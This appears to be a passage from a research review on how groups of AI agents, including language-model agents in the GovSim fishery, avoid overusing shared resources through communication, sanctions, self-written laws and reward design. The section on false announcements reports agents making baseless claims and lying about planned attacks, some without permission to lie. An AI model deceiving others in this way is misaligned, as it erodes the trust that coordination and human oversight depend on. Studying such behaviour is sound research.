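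Groups of three agents with good relationships usually managed the lake better than groups with bad ones. The difference was statistically clear in 10 of 12 comparisons across four models and three kinds of relationship. But describing relationships as good did not reliably beat leaving them out of the prompt. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, Llama 3.3 sometimes improved a great deal, and the other two models gained in some configurations and lost in others. Even telling agents that their relationships were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons. The evidence that hostility does harm is therefore clearer than the evidence that friendliness helps.

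Shen and colleagues also had teams of three agents debate exam questions. In one team, prompting the agents to welcome one another's opinions instead of resisting them raised the share of initial disagreements that ended in consensus from 34% to 77%. The share that ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer also rose, from 11% to 32%.

A fishery can fail in the same way. If the five agents in the GovSim lake agree to catch 11 tons each per month and all keep their word, they run out of fish in month four. More trust would make this mistake worse if it discouraged an agent from questioning the agreed catch.

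### Coordination without messages

Sometimes users need only a common cue, such as the date, to know whose turn it is. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, tested this with up to 64 reinforcement learners sharing a simulated fishery. Each agent could observe only its own past actions and rewards, not the stock or the other agents. The researchers then showed all the agents the same repeating sequence of numbers. The numbers were unrelated to the fish, but the agents could learn to use them to take turns, vary their effort or stop fishing at certain values.

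In the model, a stock that nobody fishes grows according to

next stock = s × exp[r(1 − s/S)]

where s is the stock, S is the level at which an unfished stock settles and r is the growth rate. With r = 1, a small stock multiplies by about 2.7 each period. If the fleet takes three-quarters of the fish every period, a small stock shrinks by about a third each time and eventually disappears. If the fleet does the same only every other period, a small stock grows by about 85% over two periods. The fishers can therefore use full effort and still keep the fish, provided that they all rest at the same time.

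The signal raised the agents' combined earnings by 258% on average and by 3,306% in the most extreme case. It also widened the range of conditions in which they could fish sustainably by 46%. Danassis and colleagues changed neither the rewards nor the learning method, so poor coordination must have caused part of the overuse in groups without the signal. However, a signal does not stop an agent that prefers to fish during the rest period.

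Learners can also develop their own messages. In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) studied four agents that each controlled a valve on a shared water plant. The plant started with 0.5 units of water, and four open valves together drew 0.1 units per step. In the main test the plant regained 0.055 units per step, so leaving every valve open would empty it in about 11 steps. To keep the plant running indefinitely, the agents had to keep their valves closed 45% of the time on average.

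The researchers compared seven learning systems. In one, the agents learned independently. In three, they shared data such as observations, and in the other three they exchanged numerical messages whose content they learned during training. The researchers trained agents under different refill rates, labelled the resulting strategies greedy or restrained according to how long the valves stayed closed, and then mixed the strategies to see which earned more.

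Independent learners had one equilibrium in which all four agents were restrained and another in which two were greedy and total earnings were lower. Of the three systems with learned messages, only NeurComm entirely removed the incentive to be greedy. In the other two, the equilibrium gave the highest total earnings but divided the water unequally, so learned messages did not guarantee a fair or stable outcome. The agents also gave their neighbours' rewards a weight of 0.1, so even NeurComm's success does not show that messages can restrain purely selfish agents.

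Language-model agents can sometimes work out how to divide a resource without exchanging messages. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with five copies of a Qwen model that could not talk and differed only in their labels, A0 to A4. When an ordinary prompt asked each agent to reason about the situation and act, the resource lasted for 27% of the 12 rounds on average. Asking agents to predict one another and respond raised this to only 32%. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first.

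Their own prompt instead asked each agent whether the group had already divided the work, and whether the task required the agents to act together, take separate shares or go in sequence. Each agent then worked out a division for the whole group and took the part that matched its label. These groups lasted 85% of the 12 rounds on average. Identical agents tend to reason alike, so they can reach the same division separately.

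When the researchers removed the question about existing roles, the figure fell to 58%, because the agents divided the lake's full capacity instead of its sustainable yield. Dividing 100 tons equally gives each agent 20 and leaves no fish. Like the sentence that gave GovSim agents the limit, the original prompt supplied much of the reasoning that the agents would otherwise have to work out in discussion.

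### Messages that arrive too late

A communication channel helps only if agents use it before they act. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each agent served a different user. The agents had to share a computing budget, machines for testing software before a release, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

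| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team with messages | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software testing | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

*Results for two Claude models. The first two rows give the value achieved relative to the best possible plan. The last gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time while the clinic also rebooked the patient they displaced.*

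In group orders and bookings, coordinators met a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did. Teams that could message therefore did worse than coordinators in all four environments. In the computing budget environment, they still did far better than silent teams, which achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible value. In the clinic, silent Opus 5 teams did better than teams that could message (81% against 69.5% in the runs available for both). Agents in the clinic could also pass on facts through shared patient notes.

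Delay was a common problem in the group orders. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it, but that agent had the message in front of it when it committed only 47–67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of the failed cases succeeded with the check, compared with 46% when they were rerun without changes. Putting one agent in charge of placing the order did little better than rerunning the cases unchanged.

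Agents also sometimes had the facts and failed to act on them. In clinic runs where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed an urgent patient. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent that told the others which jobs to prioritize helped teams of every size. A group can therefore share information and still fail because no agent takes responsibility for deciding what to do with it.

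These resources do not grow, and spending the budget badly does not destroy next month's supply. The comparison also changes two things at once, because a coordinator sees all the requests and has no single user to favour. It is good evidence that a communication channel does not make separate agents act as one, but it does not measure how often they would push a fishery past its threshold. An unread warning about a resource that can collapse suddenly would do more harm than a missed appointment.

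### Announcements that are false

Paliskara and colleagues also found that agents made claims about people that had no basis in anything the agents knew. The researchers used Opus 5 to judge the transcripts, and it found at least one such claim in 58% of its own team runs on group orders and 53% of Sonnet 5's. The study did not establish that these claims caused the poor results.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied false announcements in a game with a shared resource that could run out permanently. Twenty GPT-5 mini agents built industry and armies, attacked their neighbours and drew down a common biosphere. If the biosphere reached zero, everyone lost. The agents' prompts included the false statement that green industry could restore it.

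In the main comparison, agents could see their neighbours' holdings, and in some runs they could also announce whom they planned to attack. Announcements cut the share of runs that ended in extinction from 40% to 7% and raised the average share of the biosphere left at the end from 26% to 42%. But the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%, and attacks rose slightly, so the agents were not using announcements to make peace. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that announcements concentrated the attacks, which eliminated many agents and left the rest with a healthier biosphere. Because most agents did not survive, the result is a poor model for a fishery whose users all hope to keep fishing.

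The agents made false announcements even when the prompt had not permitted them to lie. Permission led to more false announcements, mostly bluffs and diversions rather than surprise attacks on neighbours they had promised to spare. The researchers counted an announcement as false when the agent's next move contradicted it, so some "lies" may have been changes of plan. The announcements were about attacks, whereas an agent that hides its harvest could damage a shared stock more directly.

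Among groups that could make announcements, those permitted to lie preserved slightly more of the biosphere. Giving agents a record of how truthful each neighbour had been helped more. With this record, extinction fell from 13% of runs to none, and the average share of the biosphere left rose from 40% to 54% without permission to lie and from 46% to 61% with it.

Such a record makes lying risky, because neighbours may stop believing the liar's announcements. In GovSim, agents can likewise compare each agent's public catch with what that agent promised. But a record of broken promises deters only users who expect to need their neighbours' trust again, not a user who can take the whole stock in one move. Experiments that combine talk with punishment therefore test a stronger remedy.

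## Do sanctions and binding rules prevent overshoot?

A sanction is a penalty for overuse, such as a fine, a temporary exclusion or expulsion. Unlike a record of broken promises, it can also restrain users who don't care whether their neighbours trust them. Near a threshold, users already expect some loss from a collapse, so the sanction only has to cover the difference between that expected loss and the gain from overuse.

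### How large a fine has to be

In the two-state game of Barfuss, with the same two agents and payoffs as before, an agent that overuses the environment while the other holds back gains 1.2 on average in the current period and raises the risk of collapse by ten percentage points. If each act of overuse also costs the agent a fine F, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

0.1γ × 6/(1 − 0.99γ) ≥ 1.2 − F

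Without a fine, the discount factor γ has to be at least 0.67. A fine of 0.6 halves the immediate gain and lowers the requirement to 0.50.

| Fine per act of overuse | Mutual restraint is an equilibrium above | Mutual overuse is no longer an equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

*Critical discount factors, calculated from Barfuss's game.*

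The last column matters for agents who start out overusing. At a discount factor of 0.8, two agents can stay stuck in mutual overuse without a fine, but a fine of 0.6 makes restraint the only equilibrium.

Fear of collapse restrains a large group only if collapse would do enormous harm to each member. The fine needed for the same restraint levels off as the group grows, so fines have a bigger advantage in large groups.

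| Agents | Harm per period that deters overuse without a fine | Fine that deters overuse if the harm is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | None |
| 5 | 22 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 54 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 629 | 4.9 |

*Calculated for a discount factor of 0.75, when all the other agents hold back.*

However many agents there are, the fine never has to exceed 5, the amount an agent gives up by showing restraint in this game. A group can choose the size of the fine, unlike the size of the loss from a collapse.

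These figures are for a group that catches and fines every act of overuse. If the group catches only half of the offenders, a fine of 0.6 deters no more than a fine of 0.3 that is always imposed. Mistakenly fining agents that hold back weakens deterrence further, because it reduces what they gain by holding back.

They also leave out the punisher's own losses. In the earlier group of five users, an extra unit is worth 3 to whoever takes it and lowers every user's payoff by 1 through added risk, so a fine of just over 2 would stop the offender. If imposing the fine lowers the punisher's payoff by 1.5, punishing saves the other four users 4 in total but saves the punisher only 1. Each would rather leave the job to somebody else, which gives the group a second commons problem.

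### People who police themselves

Users in the field often solve that second problem. An early version of *Covenants With and Without a Sword* cites fishers, irrigators and herders who have repeatedly made rules, watched one another and punished offenders without help from outside authorities. The title is a reply to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that covenants without a sword were mere words.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) compared laboratory groups that could only talk, groups whose members could only pay to fine one another, and groups that could do both. Fining without talk did little good once the experimenters subtracted the fines and the fees for imposing them. Groups that could agree on a plan and then punish departures from it did much better. Fines may work better with an agreed limit because players who have not settled what counts as overuse may fine one another for anything.

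The resource in those experiments produced the same yields every round and could not collapse. Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, tested a resource whose chance of destruction rose with total use. When the equilibrium carried a substantial risk, every group destroyed the resource, usually quickly. In another version, use below a certain level was safe, but groups did not settle there, even though staying there was an equilibrium that earned close to the maximum.

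This result counts against the view that fear of collapse is enough to prevent overshoot. The safe level was an equilibrium, so a player who expected the others to respect it had no reason to exceed it. But the players could not talk or punish each other, so the game cannot show whether sanctions would have saved the resource. The experiment by Maas and colleagues is better evidence on sanctions, because taxes and fines prevented destruction even though players did not know exactly where the tipping point was. The experimenters imposed those penalties, so no player had to give up anything to punish others.

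### Limits on entry and quotas

A rule can also restrict use directly. In *Governing a Groundwater Commons*, Gardner, Moore and Walker (1997) used laboratory experiments to study three kinds of water law from the American West. The first gives ownership of the water to whoever pumps it, the second restricts who may pump, and the third gives users quotas of the stock.

In the Great Fish War model, a quota can protect a stock better than a limit on entry. If fish double each period, fifty selfish users preserve the stock only if their discount factor is at least 0.98. Cutting their number to five lowers that threshold to 0.83, but the five still compete for the same fish. A quota that gave each user a separate part of the stock, safe from the others, would lower the threshold to 0.5, the same as for a sole owner.

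It is hard to stop a neighbour from pumping water from one's share of an aquifer, so a quota needs the same monitoring as a fine. A quota also doesn't prevent mistakes. The people who managed Moxnes's simulated reindeer pastures had no rivals and still overgrazed them.

### Learning whom to punish

Artificial agents can learn to exclude rivals without learning any rule about overuse, as agents in the apple game did with their beams. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) tried to get reinforcement learners to punish according to a shared standard. A first hit from an agent's beam froze the target for 25 steps and marked it. A second hit while the mark lasted removed the target for 25 steps and deducted 10 points from its score.

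Every agent had access to a record of all hits and all occasions when an agent had another in range but did not fire. Each agent used this record to train a neural network classifier to predict whether the group would punish the behaviour it was observing. An agent earned a bonus for hitting a target when its classifier predicted punishment, and a penalty twice as large for hitting one when it predicted none. Punishing is a burden that agents might otherwise leave to each other, and the bonus gives every agent an incentive to take it on.

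In one of the two games, agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so a group did best by planting a single colour. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the rest got twice as much from green. An agent took on the colour it had last planted and could turn grey when it ate, which made free riders easy to spot. In the other game, agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up before apples would grow.

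Groups with the classifier agreed on a colour or a cleaning job more often and earned more, even after counting the harm from being hit. They fired about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from firing at different targets.

The agents did not always settle on a good colour. If they happened to plant blue early on and to punish those who did not plant, the classifiers learned to label blue as approved, and the group stayed with a colour that nobody preferred. An all-blue field can still be better than a mixed one. Suppose that each colour's growth is proportional to its share of the field and that everyone eats a bit of everything. A field split equally among the colours then produces a third as many berries as an all-blue one, and an agent earns less than half as much from it. But the all-blue field gives the average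 agent only two-thirds of what an all-red or all-green field would.

The same process could enforce a catch limit that is too high, because nothing in the method ties the limit to the sustainable yield. A group in the GovSim lake that consistently punished every catch above 11 tons could still run out of fish. Köster and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by writing the classifier by hand, which helps only if the designer already knows the right limit.

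Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers partway through. When they instead let the classifiers keep learning, group earnings rose early and then fell. They could not establish why, but the classifiers may have forgotten how to recognise an offence once the agents had stopped committing it. Agents that learned only from the punishments they witnessed did worse than agents with the public record, but better than ordinary learners. Neither game had a resource that could disappear permanently.

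### Agents that write their own laws

Language-model agents can also make the rules themselves. Faulkner and colleagues (2026) let agents in the GovSim fishery elect leaders, who could set the agenda and steer the discussion, but each agent still chose its own catch. Gregory Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* gives the agents binding laws.

In Rehm's version, called GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents running the same model catch fish, discuss the results and may then propose laws written as short computer programs. A law can cap catches, confiscate the excess, move savings between agents, pay into or out of a common treasury, or remove members. The system tests each proposal on a copy of the fishery and sends faulty ones back for up to two repairs. Agents then vote on the law based on a one-sentence summary and a list of its immediate effects.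 A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round until the agents change or repeal it.

Each agent needed 7 tons a round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings fell short. Rehm used three lakes. The first could hold 100 tons throughout, enough to feed the group with 15 tons a round to spare. The second lake's capacity shrank to 65 tons, which was just enough to feed the group if the agents saved the early surplus. The third's shrank to 56 tons, enough for only four agents.

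| Lake and arrangement | Runs in which nobody starved | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Rounds with a catch above half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tons, no laws | 52.5% | 72.5% | 20.8% |
| 100 tons, laws | 75.0% | 85.0% | 19.8% |
| 65 tons, no laws | 5.0% | 20.0% | 59.8% |
| 65 tons, laws | 5.0% | 22.5% | 53.1% |
| 56 tons, no laws | 0% | 20.0% | 54.4% |
| 56 tons, laws | 2.5% | 25.0% | 57.7% |

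*Results from Rehm, with 40 runs in each row (eight models, five runs each).*

When fish were plentiful, laws raised the number of runs without starvation from 21 to 30. This difference is not statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made, though it would be on its own. Four of the nine extra successes came from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose groups emptied the lake within about three rounds without laws. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws than without them.

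Starvation is also a poor measure of overshoot. Groups of Mistral Large 3 agents without laws never took more than half of the large lake's capacity in a round, and the lake lasted in every run. Yet on average fewer than two of the five agents survived, because they fished too little, or shared the fish too unequally, to feed everyone. Across all the models, laws hardly changed how often groups took more than the sustainable yield of a full lake. The study therefore offers some evidence that self-made laws help agents survive in favorable conditions, but much less evidence that they prevent overfishing.

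### The laws that voters rejected

When the lake could not feed five agents, the group had to find food elsewhere or lose a member. The agents recognized this and proposed many removals, but voted down nearly all of them. Across the three lakes, they made 2,171 proposals and passed 531.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch cap | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
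| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would take effect only later, if at all | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Some of these refusals were reasonable. In the smallest lake, 91 of the 118 bills that named the agents to be removed tried to remove two or more at once, although a healthy lake of 56 tons could feed four. Agents facing removal voted for such bills 6% of the time, and the other agents did so 18% of the time. Agents often voted against removal bills they had written themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own removal bills 85% of the time when the bill's test selected another agent, and 3% of the time when it selected the author.

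Rehm then took one law from a run and put different versions of it to a vote outside the game. The law removed any agent that could not meet its needs once the stock fell to a certain level. Only 8.3% of votes were in favour when the stock was already that low and the ballot named the agent who would be removed, compared with 54.7% when the trigger was still some way off. Most voters mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had noticed it. In a follow-up, whether the removal was delayed affected support more than whether the ballot named the agent. An immediate removal won 15.0% of votes without a name and 9.3% with one, compared with 55.0% and 33.0% for a delayed removal.

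Rehm concludes that the form of a choice determines what agents will enact. Part of the explanation may also be that a delayed removal is a smaller harm, because it might never happen. Only 24 of the 66 removal laws that passed without naming anyone were followed by a removal in the same run, compared with 28 of the 31 that named a victim.

Deterrence normally relies on penalties that depend on a future event, and agents' willingness to vote for one is encouraging. But these laws mostly made poor deterrents because they penalized agents according to poverty, length of membership or position on a list. The law in the voting test removed agents whose last catch and savings totaled less than 7 tons, which penalized restraint because an agent could protect itself by catching more.

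Voters did distinguish punishment from sacrifice. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when a note told them that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, conditions the bill could not meet. Telling them that the removed agent would not survive lowered support by only 10 points.

### More thought, a ruler or a reserve

Rehm tried three changes in the smallest lake.

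| Change | Runs in which nobody starved | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Rounds with a catch above half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws only | 2.5% | 25.0% | 57.7% |
| Extended reasoning before proposals and decisions | 27.5% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| One agent enacts laws without a vote | 15.0% | 27.5% | 48.6% |
| A treasury of 100 units from the start | 27.5% | 32.5% | 57.3% |

Extended reasoning and the treasury reached the same headline figure in opposite ways. Groups that reasoned longer passed 62% of their proposals instead of 24%. They passed 86.5% of their proposed catch caps and overfished less often. All eleven of their successes involved removing members. In the runs that lasted 12 rounds, an average of only 2.2 agents remained, although the lake could have supported four.

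Reasoning helped in Rehm's fishery, even though Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had reported that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games. One difference is that an agent in such a game can use its reasoning to exploit the others, whereas a law in the fishery also binds the agent that wrote it.

The treasury made removing agents almost unnecessary, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The lake supplied 7 tons a round less than the five agents needed, and the treasury's 100 units could cover that shortfall for 14 rounds, longer than the run. The money paid for food, but overfishing was as common as before. Groups had to pass a law to spend the treasury, and five of the eight models never had a run without starvation, even with it. One group of Mistral Small 4 agents passed a relief law that did not subtract the payments from the treasury. The law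 passed its test because no agent was poor at the time, but the system would have cancelled the payments whenever one was.

When one agent ruled, every law it proposed took effect, but rulers still proposed bad laws or failed to propose needed ones. They enacted an average of 3.3 laws per run, slightly fewer than voters did and less than a third as many as the groups with extended reasoning.

### After the crossing

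In Rehm's smallest lake, groups that acted early did better. Nobody starved in any of the seven runs where the first removal came in the first three rounds, but agents starved in five of the six runs where it came after six rounds or more. Healthier groups may simply have legislated sooner, but theory also gives a reason to expect late sanctions to fail. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (2026) models a population whose cooperation affects a resource and whose defectors face punishment. When the punishment is only slightly stronger than a critical level, partial cooperation with an abundant resource and collapse are both stable outcomes. A group that adopts the punishment when few members cooperate and little of the resource remains can therefore still collapse.

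A strict rule may still rescue a resource that has crossed its threshold, if the resource can recover. For example, the altered GovSim lake needs two months without fishing after it crosses the threshold, and a binding ban could enforce that pause.

No penalty can restore a resource that has reached an absorbing state, so sanctions have to deter users beforehand. Some kinds stop working when a user is considering taking everything that is left. Expulsion is the clearest example, because a farm that empties Diekert's reservoir loses nothing by being barred from it.

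Fines have a similar weakness if users pay them out of their catch. In the earlier game with a limit somewhere between 40 and 120 tons, a user who takes 36 tons while the others keep to 12 raises their own expected catch from 9 to 16.2. A fine worth 7.2 tons removes the temptation if the offender has to pay even when the resource collapses. If the group can collect only from fish the offender lands, the fine has to be about 18.3 tons. Collecting a deposit from every user in advance avoids this problem, because the group can keep an offender's deposit even if the resource collapses.

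The threat of punishment must also be believable. Once the resource has collapsed, punishing whoever caused it leaves the other users worse off and doesn't restore the resource, so users who care only about their own gain would not do it. An automatic penalty, such as a forfeited deposit, doesn't depend on their willingness to punish. An authority that manages many lakes also has a reason to enforce the penalty, because users of the other lakes will see whether it does.

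## Does changing the reward prevent overshoot?

Sanctions require someone to notice overuse and penalise it. Designers of artificial agents can also change what the agents try to maximise. One way is reward shaping, which adds terms to an agent's reward to change what it learns. Some terms only help the agent learn faster in the same game. Others, such as a tax or a share in the neighbours' catches, change which behaviour benefits the agent, and only these can remove a conflict of interest.

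### Guidance that leaves the game unchanged

A learner on the GovSim lake gets the benefit of an extra ton immediately, while the damage appears months later. A designer can bring the bad news forward by giving every state of the lake a score, called its potential, and adjusting the agent's reward whenever the score changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the standard formula for the extra reward:

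F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the old state, s′ is the new one, Φ is the potential and γ is the agent's discount factor.

Suppose the potential is the number of tons in the lake and γ is 0.9. If all five users take 10 tons from a full lake, it refills to 100 and each gets an extra reward of 90 − 100 = −10. If one user takes 11 tons instead, the lake refills only to 98 and the extra reward is −11.8. The additional ton adds 1 to that user's reward but immediately subtracts 1.8, so the learner's early estimates no longer favor 11 tons.

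Over the whole future, however, the extra rewards add up to the same amount whatever the agent does. An agent that keeps the lake full gets −10 every month, which adds up to −100 after discounting. An agent that empties the lake at once gets −100 in the first month and nothing afterwards. In general, the later potentials cancel and leave only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Because this amount is the same for every plan, it can't change how the plans rank. Devlin and Kudenko use this to prove that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria of a game with several learners unchanged, however many of them receive it.

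Only potential-based shaping has this general guarantee. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that for any other form of shaping, there may be a game in which the added reward changes the equilibria. The guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method for dividing credit among cooperating agents, depends on this because it updates its estimates of each agent's contribution as the agents learn.

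Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the learners reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where one agent could choose a safe reward of 9 or take the pair to a stage where matching choices earned 10 and mismatched choices earned −10. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate in 72% of 100 runs. A helpful potential raised this to 100%. A potential that encouraged mismatched choices lowered it to zero, but the agents then settled on the safe reward, which is also an equilibrium. They settled on mismatched choices, which no equilibrium of the original game includes, only when given a bonus that was not potential-based.

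In the two-state collapse game, shaping could therefore help agents with discount factors between 0.67 and 0.91, where mutual restraint and mutual overuse are both equilibria. Below 0.67, no potential function can make mutual restraint an equilibrium.

Designers can break the guarantee by accident if they stop a training run when the resource collapses. Suppose the collapsed state has a potential of −50, every other state has a potential of zero and γ is 0.9. An agent that causes a permanent collapse gets −45 immediately and then 5 in every later period. After discounting, these later rewards exactly cancel the loss. If the run ends at the collapse, the agent never receives them, and the −45 becomes a real penalty. A designer may want that penalty, but it changes the game the agents are playing.

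### How much agents have to care

A more direct approach is to include other agents' rewards in an agent's own. In the two-state game, suppose an agent maximises

(1 − w) × its own reward + w × the other agent's reward

where w is between 0 and 1. If both agents hold back, each gets 1, so the weighted reward is also 1. If only one overuses the environment, it averages 2.2 in the current period and its partner averages −2.3, counting the risk of collapse. The overuser's weighted reward is therefore

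2.2(1 − w) − 2.3w = 2.2 − 4.5w

This falls to 1 when w is 1.2/4.5, or about 0.27. At that weight, even an agent that ignores the future gains nothing by overusing the environment while its partner holds back. Without the immediate risk of collapse, the required weight would be 0.40. The risk of collapse and concern for others therefore reinforce each other, and together they can prevent overuse at lower levels than either would need alone.

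| Weight on the other agent's reward | Mutual restraint is an equilibrium above | Mutual overuse is no longer an equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

*Critical discount factors when both agents use the same weight, calculated from the two-state game.*

In larger groups, each agent has to give the others' rewards more weight to remove the immediate gain from overuse. If an agent's own reward counts as 1, it has to count the other agent's reward at 0.36 in a pair, each of the other four at 0.61 in a group of five, and each of the other 99 at 0.69 in a group of a hundred. These weights level off only if the designer adds up everyone's rewards. If the agent instead splits a total weight of 1 between its own reward and the average reward of the others, the weight required on that average rises from 0.27 in a pair to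 0.71 in a group of five and 0.99 in a group of a hundred, because one agent's overuse has little effect on the average when the harm is spread across 99 others.

Concern for others also makes an agent easy to exploit. At a weight of 0.3, an agent holds back even when its partner overuses the environment every period. In each prosperous period, a selfish, short-sighted partner would then average 2.2 and the caring agent −2.3, and the environment would still have a 10% chance of collapsing.

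### Guilt and envy in the orchard

People often dislike unequal outcomes, and some of the early attempts to make learners cooperate copied this trait. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a version of a standard economic formula:

utility = own reward − α × average amount by which others are ahead − β × average amount by which the agent is ahead

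Each term averages over all the other agents, counting zero for those who are not ahead (in the α term) or not behind (in the β term). Hughes and colleagues compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt. Because agents rarely earn rewards at the same time, the formula compares running totals that give less weight to older rewards.

In the two-state game, guilt works like the weight w for an agent that is ahead, because weighting a poorer partner's reward is the same as subtracting part of the lead. Envy has the opposite effect unless agents can punish. An agent that holds back while its partner overuses the environment falls behind, so envy gives it another reason to overuse. Even an α of 0.2 would keep mutual overuse an equilibrium at every discount factor below 1.

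Hughes and colleagues let agents punish each other in Harvest, a variant of Perolat's apple game with five agents and slower regrowth. Each agent can fire a beam that deducts 1 point from its own score and 50 from the target's.

Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, even when all five agents had it. Envy helped much more, and one envious agent in five was enough for the group to harvest sustainably. That agent fined the others when they took too much, which solved the problem of who should give up reward to punish them. But the fines wasted much of what the group gained. Guilt worked better in another game, where agents had to clean a river before apples would grow, because a guilty agent could quickly reduce its lead by cleaning. In Harvest, a guilty agent has to learn which apples to leave alone, and this changes with the apples nearby.

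The added rewards helped partly because they came immediately. When the researchers delayed the envy signal in Harvest, the agents no longer learned to police each other effectively. Delaying the guilt signal in the river game also removed its benefit. These rewards changed the agents' incentives, but they also turned a distant loss into an immediate one, as a good shaping potential does. So the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the new motives and how much from easier learning.

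### Rewards for influence and for the group's total

Agents can also learn to harvest better from a reward unrelated to fairness. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what others did. At each step, the method estimated how another agent would have acted if the first agent had chosen differently. The more the actual choice changed the other agent's likely action, the larger the reward.

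| How the agents learned | Total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|
| Own apples and fines only | 485 |
| With inequity aversion, from Hughes and colleagues | 750 |
| With a reward for influence through actions | 1,073 |
| With a reward for influence through messages | 951 |
| With influence estimated by each agent's own model of the others | 588 |

*Final results reported by Jaques and colleagues.*

The last method is the most realistic because each agent trains independently and needs no access to the others' internals. It beat ordinary learning but not inequity aversion. The larger gains show that the ordinary learners could have done much better without any instruction to protect the apples. Coordination is one likely reason for the gains. In the river game, an agent with the influence reward moved only to get an apple, so others could tell from its movements where apples had appeared. The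 researchers saw a similar effect in Harvest, but they acknowledge that an agent might also influence others in ways that hurt the group.

A high total doesn't prove restraint, either. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, which made it easier for the other four to harvest sustainably and raised the total. Jaques and colleagues excluded these runs. They also reported results from the best settings found in a search, so the figures are better evidence of what each method can achieve than of what it usually achieves.

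In a separate test, Hughes and colleagues gave each agent its own reward plus a fraction of the sum of everyone else's. They tried fractions from 0 to 2, and 0.85 worked best. This raised the group's total reward in both games but left individual rewards extremely unequal, and in the river game some agents never received any. An agent trained to increase the total has no incentive to spread it evenly. Hughes and colleagues also warn of the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent that contributes little still gets the group's reward and so has little to learn from.

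### A bonus for cooperative neighbours

More recent work rewards agents for the cooperation around them. *MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) placed 40,000 agents on a grid where each belonged to five overlapping groups of five. A cooperator put one unit into each of its groups' pots, and each pot was multiplied by r and shared equally among the group. Each agent also received a bonus of 0.75 points for every cooperator among itself and its four neighbours.

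Without the bonus, all the agents defected when r was below 5 and cooperated when it was above 5. With the bonus, they switched to full cooperation at 4.4. The result was the same in all 50 runs at each value of r on either side of the switch.

Yang and colleagues describe the bonus as local feedback that does not alter the original game structure. But the agent counts itself among the cooperators, so it earns an extra 0.75 whenever it cooperates. Each unit it contributes to a group returns r/5, which makes the total gain from cooperating in five groups

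5 × (r/5 − 1) + 0.75 = r − 4.25

Cooperation therefore becomes the better choice for a selfish agent at r = 4.25, close to where the agents actually switched. The bonus works mainly by making cooperation more rewarding, and it fails when it is too small to offset what an agent loses by cooperating, as at r = 4.1, where all the agents still ended up defecting.

This game has no stock that agents can deplete. A similar bonus in a fishery would reward agents for having restrained neighbours, but the designer would first have to decide how small a catch counts as restraint.

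### An allocator for human users

Designers can change what people gain by taking more, even though they can't change what people care about. *Collective action and cooperation among users of common-pool resources* describes an online experiment in which participants chose how fast to extract a resource while seeing its level and their neighbours' behaviour. Participants cooperated only when the experimenters rewarded them for shared goals.

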